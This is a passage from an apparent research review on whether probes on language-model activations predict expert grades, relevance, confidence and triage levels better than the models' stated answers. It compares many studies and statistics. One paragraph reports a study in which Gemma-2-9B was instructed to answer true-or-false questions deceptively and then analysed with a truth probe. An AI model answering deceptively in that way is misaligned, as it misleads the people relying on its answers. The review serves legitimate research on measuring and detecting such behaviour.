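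However, the result doesn't show that the judges' scores express everything their activations contain. Neither the stated scores nor the probe's predictions were related to the human scores. With 80 answers, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction for a single judge. Averaging over 50 judges only partly reduces this noise, because they all graded the same answers. The probe also seems to have had no more than 80 human scores to learn from, compared with hundreds or thousands of labels in the pairwise tests.

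Larger samples from the same benchmarks show some agreement between judges and humans. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found an average correlation between the two of 0.09 on Samiksha. On Pariksha, where they used 1,182 answers and five mostly larger judges such as GPT-4 and Grok 4, the correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.42 depending on the rubric. Human raters correlated with one another at 0.36 to 0.47. A probe test with those judges and that many answers would be much more informative, although it would have to leave out the closed models.

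The reasoning behind the prediction is also doubtful, because a judge can reward a long answer without seeing a shorter one beside it. Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't report how well length predicts the human scores on either benchmark, so their guide to when probes help remains untested on both.

### Gains in other single-answer studies

In *Beyond the Surface*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did find an improvement. They read the scores for the possible grades from every layer of a model in the same way, rather than only from the last layer, then combined the results and took the average grade, weighted by probability. They tested six open models on three benchmarks in which people had rated answers from 1 to 5.

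Across the six models, the rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.43 for stated scores and 0.50 for the combined layers. About a third of this gain came from averaging over the possible grades in the last layer, and the rest came from earlier layers. Most of the gain doesn't come from training on human labels, because giving every layer equal weight, which requires no labels, still produced an average of 0.48.

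*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows how coarse models' stated scores can be. Across ten sampled ratings of the same answer, even the most consistent judge models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, gave both answers the same score out of ten in about 40% of pairs, although GPT-4 had preferred one of them.

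The researchers then trained probes on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested them on whether the preferred answer in a pair got the higher score, breaking ties at random, and on how well scores for single answers correlated with ratings by people or GPT-4. The ranges in the table cover two sets of training data, and the correlations for Prometheus use only the six benchmarks on which it has both kinds of score.

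| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly, stated | Pairs ranked correctly, probe | Correlation with ratings, stated | Correlation with ratings, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 79–80% | 0.59 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 73% | 0.36 | 0.36–0.37 |

The probes ranked pairs better than the stated scores did, partly because probes almost never produce ties. They were no better at matching ratings, and for two of the three judges they were worse. This is partly because a probe that learns only which of two answers is better tends to push its outputs towards 0 or 1, which lowers its correlation with the ratings even if the order is right. The researchers also had the judges rank 22 answers to the same prompt and compared the order with GPT-5 mini's. In this test, probes trained on similar prompts beat stated scores for all three judges (0.43 against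 0.38 for Phi-4, for example), but probes trained on other data did worse than stated scores for Phi-4 and Qwen3.

Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that these studies don't contradict their null result. They point out that Lai and colleagues scored single answers instead of pairs, used ordinary instead of adversarial material, and combined layers instead of training a probe. They propose that reading activations helps whenever the error arises at the output stage, which can happen because of surface features or badly calibrated probabilities for the possible grades.

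This doesn't explain the null result very well. The two rubric benchmarks also use single answers and ordinary material, so the first two differences distinguish Lai and colleagues' study from the LLMBar test but not from the rubric test. The proposal is also hard to test unless researchers can identify an output-stage error without first checking whether the activations do better. A simpler explanation is that the judges in the studies with gains already agreed moderately with human ratings, while the judges in the rubric test didn't agree with human ratings at all.

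More recent work separates how a judge uses the scale from how it ranks texts. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) trained small corrections to a judge model's activations so that its probabilities for each grade would match the spread of grades that human raters gave. They used 14 sets of human judgments, 11 of them on ordered scales. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the average distance from the human spread (where 0 is a perfect match) fell from 0.565 to 0.352. A correction that used only the judge's output probabilities, trained on the same ratings, reduced the distance to 0.377, which is nearly 90% of the improvement from correcting the activations.

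On the 11 ordered scales, the rank correlation with average human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579, while the best of the other methods that left the judge's weights unchanged reached 0.474. When Lyu and colleagues tried Lai and colleagues' method on the same judge, it scored 0.425, slightly worse than the judge's own scores. The improvement to 0.579 is the strongest evidence here that activations can improve the order of single-answer grades as well as their scale. However, the corrections were learned from human ratings on each benchmark, and early tests suggested that they transfer poorly to others.

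### Grading search results

Companies and researchers test search engines by judging how relevant each result is to a query, and they increasingly use language models as the judges. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) compared stated grades with probes on 11,386 pairs of a query and a passage. Human assessors had graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. The pairs come from only 54 queries, and the researchers tested each probe on queries that were not in its training data.

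The table shows agreement with the assessors as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each cell gives kappa for the stated grade, then for the probe. The first two comparisons reduce the scale to a yes-or-no label, and the third keeps all four grades and penalises larger errors more.

| Model | Share of passages graded 0 (humans: 68%) | Grade 1 or above | Grade 2 or above | All four grades |
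|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.43 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38% | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 28% | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.39 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24% | 0.19 / 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| Gemma3-4B | 23% | 0.19 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.32 |

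Whether probes or stated grades do better depends on the model and the threshold. Stated grades did better in all three comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B, while probes did better in all three for Aya, Llama and Gemma. For the other two Qwen models, probes were better at separating irrelevant passages from the rest, but stated grades were better at picking out the clearly relevant ones. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between groups of test queries.

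The size of the gap closely follows how generously each model grades. Qwen2.5-7B gave grade 0 about as often as the assessors did, and its stated grades needed no correction. The three models that gave grade 0 least often had the largest gaps. Aya gave the top grade to 37% of the passages it graded, compared with the assessors' 6%. Training on the assessors' grades helps the probes avoid this mistake. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the models may hold a relevance estimate that generation distorts, but they didn't test whether moving the cut-offs between the stated grades would close the gap. A four-level scale leaves little room for this, since a passage wrongly graded 3 can't be distinguished from one that deserves a 3. The model's probabilities for each grade would allow finer adjustments.

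Choosing a different model would help about as much as adding a probe. Across all four grades, the highest kappa was 0.439 for stated grades (Qwen3-8B) and 0.443 for probes (Qwen3.5-9B).

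## Does a successful probe show that the model knows the answer?

A successful probe shows that a grade is recoverable, which is much weaker than showing that the model knows the grade and fails to report it. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about their judges, and the same distinction applies to any expert scale:

- **Recoverability:** the activations predict the grade. Researchers test this by training a probe and scoring it on new cases.
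- **Influence:** changing the activations changes the output. Researchers test this by steering the model, deleting part of its activations, or copying in activations from a run on a different input.
- **Use:** the model relied on this information when it formed its answer. This is the hardest to show, because a model can respond to a push in a direction that it doesn't normally rely on. One test is to remove only this information and check whether the model's answers get worse.

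Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a probe can recover information about the answer from a judge model and that edits inside the network can change the model's verdict, but they leave open whether the model uses the information the probe recovers. Across 39 judges, how early in the network an edit could change the verdict was almost unrelated to how much a probe improved on the verdict (rank correlation 0.06).

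A probe can also rely on different information than the model does when it answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing the shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

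The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12% against 8.5%). The flips also didn't uncover hidden correct answers. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "true" to "false", and accuracy did not improve. Tiwari and colleagues also cite earlier amnesic probing experiments, which removed a property from a model's activations. In those experiments, a probe's accuracy at predicting the property did not reliably indicate how much the model's performance depended on it.

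In medicine, there is little evidence even that what a probe finds influences the model's answers. Steering along Tayebi Arasteh's grade direction did no better than steering at random. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the triage study with the 53-point gap, found only one kind of edit that seemed to do more good than harm.

### An unequal contest

Suppose a doctor and a clerk with no medical training take Tayebi Arasteh's grading test. The doctor has only the instruction and the four permitted answers, while the clerk has studied 14,425 claims together with their grades. The clerk could easily score higher by noticing that about half of the grades are "low" and that certain phrases tend to go with certain grades. That result would not show that the doctor knew the right grades and failed to state them.

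Most comparisons give labelled examples to the probe but not to the model. Basu and colleagues, for example, trained each probe on 320 labelled messages and gave the model no labelled examples. The probe may therefore learn something from the labels that the model doesn't know.

The simplest remedy is to give the probe and the judges the same labels. When researchers did this, the probe did only slightly better on suicide risk, and it did worse than judges fine-tuned on 256 labels.

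An easier option is to train a second classifier on the model's output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows why this matters with an example, adapted here to grades. Suppose half of all claims have strong evidence and deserve "high", and the other half have weak evidence and deserve "low". The model always gives "low" a score of 0, and gives "high" a score of −1 when the evidence is strong and −2 when it is weak. It picks the grade with the higher score, so it always answers "low" and gets every strong claim wrong. A probe on its activations could grade every claim correctly, but so could a rule that answers "high" whenever the model's score for "high" is above −1.5, because the information reached the output scores and only the cut-off was wrong.

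In general, the information lost between the final activations and the scores is

$$I(Z;R\mid S) = H(Z\mid S) - H(Z\mid R)$$

where $Z$ is the correct grade, $R$ the final activations, $S$ the scores, and $H$ the uncertainty about the grade that remains once $R$ or $S$ is known. Comparing a probe with the model's top answer doesn't measure this quantity. Comparing a classifier trained on $R$ with one trained on $S$ comes closer.

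Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on a small model, Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which word was paired with another in a list of six pairs. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the classifier using activations was right 14% of the time and the one using scores 18%, with no reliable difference by the study's main measure. But guessing at random among the six listed words would be right 17% of the time, so neither classifier had learned enough for the test to be very informative.

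### Baselines and transfer

Equal labels don't rule out shortcuts in the text. A text baseline tests for these shortcuts, and the evidence-grade probes failed that test. Tayebi Arasteh found that probes on different models tended to order the claims similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.39. Some agreement is expected because the probes learned from the same labels and wording, though the models could also encode evidence strength in similar ways.

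Some probes beat text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate. Two text classifiers, one using short word sequences and the other using sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate text model), were each about 62% accurate. Testing expert grades this way would require weakly supported claims that sound authoritative and strongly supported claims that sound tentative.

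Researchers should also compare the probe with a majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer. They should test the probe within each source so that it can't succeed by recognising where a case came from.

The most demanding check is whether the probe transfers to a new scale. This test is fair only if "strong" means something similar on both scales, which was not the case for Tayebi Arasteh's three systems.

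### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling, including a meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a verb and "ran" as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

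| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Both probes were about equally accurate on the real task. But the neural network learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is little evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random tags *selectivity*, and recommend using probes with high selectivity.

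Later work questions how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table could solve the control task by storing each word's random tag, so the task may be too trivial to resemble real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity to memorise.

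*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity on control tasks as a sign that a model encodes the property. The evidence-grade probes show why this goes too far. They did far better with real labels than with shuffled ones, but word counts predicted the grades even better than the probes did. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between wording and grade, so it can't show whether the probes relied on that link.

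A test closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give each medical topic a random grade, so that every claim about dentistry might be graded "high". If a probe learned these grades as easily as the real ones, it might be predicting the real ones by recognising topics.

### Recall of knowledge or truth?

A probe that passes these checks may still detect a different property from the one in its labels. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang and colleagues, argues that this happens with probes for truth. They asked two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as where a named person was born. Llama completed 3,506 correctly.

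The researchers then divided the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the sentence. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the name and the city often appear together in its training data. If the change was smaller, they called the error *unassociated*, as when a model has learned nothing about an obscure person and guesses a city. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

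The table shows the AUROC of several signals for separating each kind of error from correct answers. The researchers trained the probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
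| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probes were good at detecting guesses but much worse at detecting false answers based on a learned association. Page views alone were nearly as good at detecting guesses. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were errors not based on a learned association. A probe that seems to detect truth may therefore mostly detect whether the model has learned much about the subject.

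Training the model to decline such questions had similarly uneven results. Llama refused 82% of new unassociated errors after training on that type, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on those.

The researchers conclude that activations "primarily" reflect the recall of knowledge. This is reasonable, although AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.69 suggest that activations still carry some information about truth. Part of the result was also likely from the start, because the researchers defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject in the way correct answers usually do.

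Cheang and colleagues tested short factual completions and didn't ask the models to state their confidence. Their result suggests testing probes for expert grades on familiar treatments with weak evidence and obscure ones with strong evidence, because a probe that had learned familiarity instead of evidence strength would get both wrong.

### Three measures on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared a model's stated confidence with a probe and with the model's consistency, meaning how much ten sampled answers to the same question agree. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of factual and mathematical questions. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of these correctly.

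The table shows how well each signal predicts whether the answer is correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Resolution measures how well a signal separates groups of questions with different accuracy, so higher is better. The last row is a comparison calculated from the 28% accuracy.

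| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Consistency | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always predict 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three signals but was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Consistency was the best at separating them and requires no access to activations, although sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. A probe that beats a single stated grade may therefore do no better than the consistency of repeated answers from the same model.

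The researchers adjusted the stated confidence separately for each combination of model and question set, so its good calibration in this comparison comes from the adjustment rather than the model. When they asked for confidence from 0 to 100, 87% of the responses were 90 or higher. The adjustment also lets each signal reflect which question sets are easy. This is the main reason the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after adjustment. Some of the resolution in the table therefore probably comes from differences between question sets.

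Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer would be correct. In effect, it predicted the consistency measure before the model had written anything, so it's unsurprising that consistency itself did better.

At the first layer where each probe worked, a text baseline, which is a classifier using only the question's words, did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set. At their best layers, the probes beat the baseline in all 11, by 0.04 to 0.13. But the researchers had kept only combinations in which the probe beat the baseline at some layer, and picking the best of 21 layers on the same questions inflates the probe's score.

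### Shallow signals can still be useful

Tayebi Arasteh replies that the gap requires only a recoverable signal that is missing from the answer. This still holds in practice, because a clinician who wants a warning about weak evidence doesn't need the detector to understand medicine. But comparing the stated grades with the reference grades is enough to show that the stated grades fail, without a probe.

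Whether a probe is useful also has to be tested separately. Tayebi Arasteh's probes for flagging weakly supported claims had a median AUROC of 69.2% and were right on 70.6% of claims. But 72.9% of the test claims counted as weakly supported, so flagging every claim would have been more accurate. The probes could still help a reviewer decide which claims to check first, although a text classifier does about as well.

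Mukherjee and Sitaram give a more promising example. They trained a small model to choose between answers, using preference labels from a judge's verdicts, a probe or people. On 80 test pairs from the adversarial benchmark, the model was right 46% of the time when trained on the verdicts, 79% when trained on the probe's labels and 83% when trained on human labels. The probe's labels were useful whether or not the judge had used the same information. But always choosing the shorter answer does about as well on that benchmark, so much of the benefit may come from length.

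The table below compares the main studies on these checks. "Partly" means the result was mixed or covered only part of the check, and a dash means no reported result.

| Check | Tayebi Arasteh, evidence | Basu and colleagues, triage | Sarfati and colleagues, forecasts | Mukherjee and Sitaram, pairwise judging | Ghosh and colleagues, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe leads when the model's output is also fitted to labels | – | – | Partly (maths only) | Partly | Partly |
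| Probe beats a text baseline | No | – | – | Partly (surface features only) | Partly |
| Probe beats a constant answer | No (median probe) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe works within one source | Weakly | – | Partly (calibration) | Yes, on most benchmarks | Yes |
| Probe transfers to a new scale or dataset | No | – | Partly (calibration) | No | – |
| Editing activations beats a random edit | No | Partly | – | Yes | – |

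## Does the output format cause the gap?

A model's stated grade might be less accurate than a probe's prediction because of the form the answer has to take, because of how developers trained the model, or because the model doesn't know where experts draw the lines between grades. If the format causes the gap, asking for the grade in another form, or reading the score distribution instead of the single grade, should recover most of what a probe finds. If training causes it, the gap should be small in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and grow once developers tune them to follow instructions. If the model doesn't know where experts draw the lines, showing it some graded examples should close the gap.

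These explanations can overlap. Training may lead a model to put nearly all its probability on one grade, and the score distribution would then add little information beyond the stated grade. Examples can also fail to convey a convention, as the eight in Tayebi Arasteh's few-shot prompt may have.

### What a single grade leaves out

Suppose a model grades two claims on a four-level scale and always states its most probable grade. The probabilities here are invented.

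| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Stated grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Claim B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4 | 3.48 |

Both claims get the same stated grade, although the model gives claim A a 35% chance of belonging in the bottom two grades and claim B only 10%. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent scores from judge models, and recommends using the probability-weighted average as the score. The average puts claim B above claim A, but it also loses information. Claim A's average of 3.0 suggests moderate evidence, yet the model gives grade 3 a lower probability than either grade 2 or grade 4.

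Reading the distribution doesn't require the model to write anything. Lyu and colleagues take the scores for the permitted grade tokens at the end of the prompt and apply a softmax to those alone. If several tokens can express the same answer, such as "Yes" and "YES", their probabilities need to be added. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for yes-or-no verdicts and describes a single sampled verdict as a one-bit version of the resulting probability. The method also works on closed models if the developer's interface returns token probabilities.

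*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) uses the shape of the whole distribution. The *surprisal* of a grade is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely grades have high surprisal. For claim A, the surprisals of grades 1 to 4 are 4.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.3 bits. The curve of these values dips at grades 2 and 4, which shows that the model is split between those two grades. The distribution's *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, is the average surprisal weighted by probability. It is 1.8 bits for claim A and 1.4 for claim B, out of a maximum of 2.

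Katz computed surprisal curves for scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 9, on tasks such as identifying causal statements and figurative language. Surprisal tended to be lowest near the expected grade, and entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items. However, the grade with the lowest surprisal is always the most probable one, which is the grade the model would state anyway. A surprisal curve can therefore show that a grade is doubtful or distinguish two claims with the same grade, but it can't show that the top choice is wrong.

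### How much does the score distribution recover?

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judge models on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The probability-weighted average of a judge's possible scores agreed with people more often than its most probable score did in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and question types. When the judges scored each answer from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

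Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and the average picked the preferred answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking these ties is worth about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 of the 4 points. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. So the distribution contained slight preferences that the stated scores didn't show, but using it rarely changed which answer ranked higher when the stated scores clearly differed. GPT-4o's stated scores still tied in 20% of pairs on a finer scale of 1 to 99.

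Stated probabilities also bunch together, even though a model could write any number. In *TRIAGE*, two models estimated the risk of death for 3,228 intensive-care patients, again without reasoning first. *TRIAGE* compared the probabilities the models wrote with those they assigned to the answer token.

| Model | Share covered by the seven commonest values, written | Share covered, token | Distinct values, written | Distinct values, token |
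|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.3% | 10.5% | 55 | 1,375 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 14.0% | 37 | 137 |

The most common written value covered about a third of the patients. At these rates, at least 16% of all pairs of patients must have received the same estimate, so a hospital couldn't use the estimates to tell which patient in such a pair was at greater risk. A probe could do better than the written estimates just by avoiding these ties, though these counts don't show that the finer token probabilities put patients in the right order.

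The score distribution becomes much less useful when a model reasons before it answers. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b gave its chosen outcome a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer token repeated it. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. When models reasoned first, the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, and the accuracy of Llama's average score fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

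Researchers can recover some of the lost gradation by sampling many answers and counting how often each outcome appears. But in *TRIAGE*, this method needed around 30 samples per patient to identify deaths better than a single written probability. No way of reading the distribution of answers can help much if that distribution is unrelated to the expert grades, as it may have been in Mukherjee and Sitaram's rubric test.

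### A shared evaluator with separate outputs

If format causes the gap, a model should form one judgment and then convert it into whichever answer format is requested. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Their tasks included judging grammar, the similarity of two sentences, the sentiment of reviews and the helpfulness of answers.

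They began with pairs of prompts that asked the same question about opposite cases, such as a five-star review and a one-star review of equal length. For each connection between two components of the model, they estimated how much it contributed to the difference between the two ratings:

$$\text{contribution} \approx (\mathbf{s}_{1} - \mathbf{s}_{2}) \cdot \nabla_R$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_{1}$ and $\mathbf{s}_{2}$ are the sending component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\nabla_R$ measures how sensitive the model's average rating is to a change at the receiving component. The connections with the largest contributions form a *circuit*. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections to their values on the first prompt recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

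The researchers then traced a second circuit on the same examples, using a prompt that asked for a category such as yes or no. They call the parts found in both circuits the *latent evaluator* and the rest *task formatters*. In Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, for example, 3 of the 17 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) were shared, 9 were specific to ratings and 5 to categories. The shared parts were mostly in the middle and later layers.

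The researchers removed the latent evaluator's connections one by one to test what it does. Judgments usually held until a certain number of connections were gone, then collapsed. In a separate test, the researchers switched off the evaluator's components and measured the models' general knowledge. The table shows accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge.

| Model | Intact | Without the latent evaluator | Without equally many random components |
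|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that judgment is separate from knowledge in every model except Gemma-3-12B. The results for the larger Qwen model fit this conclusion well. But in the two smallest models, removing the evaluator still lowered clinical knowledge scores by about 30 points. Removing random components did more harm, but those components could come from early layers on which everything else depends. In Gemma-3-27B, neither removal did any harm, so the comparison provides little evidence that judgment and knowledge are separate.

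The most direct test of the format explanation copied the latent evaluator's activations from a prompt that led to a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would otherwise lead to "no". If the evaluator encodes a judgment that works in any format, the answer should change to "yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it did at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. But in the other four models, fewer than half of the answers changed in 16 of 19 cases.

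The researchers attribute these failures to formatters that don't accept the copied pattern. They acknowledge that the pattern could instead be specific to ratings, but consider this less likely. They point out that a steering vector from one rating task, such as grammar, raises ratings on unrelated tasks. But a vector that simply made high numbers more likely would do the same. Such a vector would also fail to carry over from yes-or-no prompts to ratings, and this transfer did fail. The evidence that a single judgment feeds several outputs is therefore good in one model and weak in the rest.

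As an example of inconsistency, the paper's introduction reports that Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers may be consistent, because a grader whose cut-off for "similar" is above 3 could give both.

An appendix addresses the gap more directly by comparing four ways of getting a grade, each measured by its rank correlation with human labels. The table averages the published results over the five models.

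| Source of the grade | Sentence similarity | Review sentiment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grade | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Average of the score distribution | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Probe trained on human labels | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Single direction in the latent evaluator | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The average of the score distribution beat the stated grade in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, and did at least as well as the probe in 10. The probe had a clear advantage only on sentence similarity, where the average closed about half of the gap. This is good evidence that part of what probes recover is already available at the output. However, the gaps were small to begin with, and none of the tasks requires professional expertise.

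### Does free text reveal better triage?

The published test of ChatGPT Health, in which the service missed about half of the emergencies, required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The model also had to state its confidence, rely only on the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran two studies to find out how much this format affects the results, but the findings conflicted.

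The first used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models chose an acceptable level of care 63.6% of the time under the strict format and 70.1% when they answered ordinary patient messages in free text. The researchers then tested one asthma emergency, changing only the answer format, with 25 runs per model.

| Model | Recommended emergency care, forced letter | Recommended emergency care, free text |
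|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

For three of the models, the gap seems to come entirely from the output format. They could identify the emergency in words but chose the wrong letter. An earlier version of the paper, which contained only this study, concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage.

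The second study was a more faithful replication and did not support that conclusion. It ran six models on 60 of the original test's vignettes. A physician checked that rewriting the vignettes as patient messages had not changed the facts or their urgency. The table shows how often the models chose an acceptable level and how often they rated the four unambiguous emergencies too low.

| Input | Answer | Acceptable level | Emergencies rated too low |
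|---|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original vignette | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free-text answers to patient messages were slightly worse than letters chosen under the original format, and clearly worse than letters chosen in response to the same messages. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 9 points relative to the original format, while three of the models changed by less than one point. Even the asthma result reversed. On the original test's asthma case without measurements, the models chose D in 4 of 12 runs under the original format, but none of their 12 free-text answers to the patient's message counted as D.

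One reason for the reversal is that the first study changed several things at once. Its free-text condition also dropped the system prompt, and some of its patient messages left out measurements. Scoring also matters, because a letter answer needs no interpretation, while two other language models had to convert each free-text answer into a level. They disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to patient messages.

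One of the four emergency vignettes describes diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, without laboratory results. When asked for a letter, the models chose D in all 12 runs. In free text, they told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scoring models usually converted this advice to C, "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". The advice is more urgent than C but less absolute than D, and the scale has no level in between. Every free-text answer that counted as too low on the four emergencies was scored C. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on information that the model didn't have.

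Some of the disagreement is about the scale's convention. A physician reviewed 15 contested answers and agreed with at least one scoring model about what each answer literally recommended, but the level the physician chose was within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6 of the 15. Another small test added instructions to separate how serious a condition is from how soon a doctor must see the patient. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, the highest score in the paper, although from a single run.

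These results show that format can change the same model's stated grade enough to create or remove a large gap. They don't show that free text reveals a better judgment that the letter conceals. The researchers acknowledge that, because each format produced a new response, they can't separate a change in the model's advice from a change in how it was scored. Comparing a probe with "the model's answer" on these vignettes would give a different gap for each format.

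### What happens when the model picks a letter?

In the companion paper on small open models, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an earlier version of these patient messages to look for the format effect in the activations. Whether free text raised or lowered accuracy again depended on the model. It raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55% to 72% but lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 82% to 72%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 75% to 68%, a difference that could be chance.

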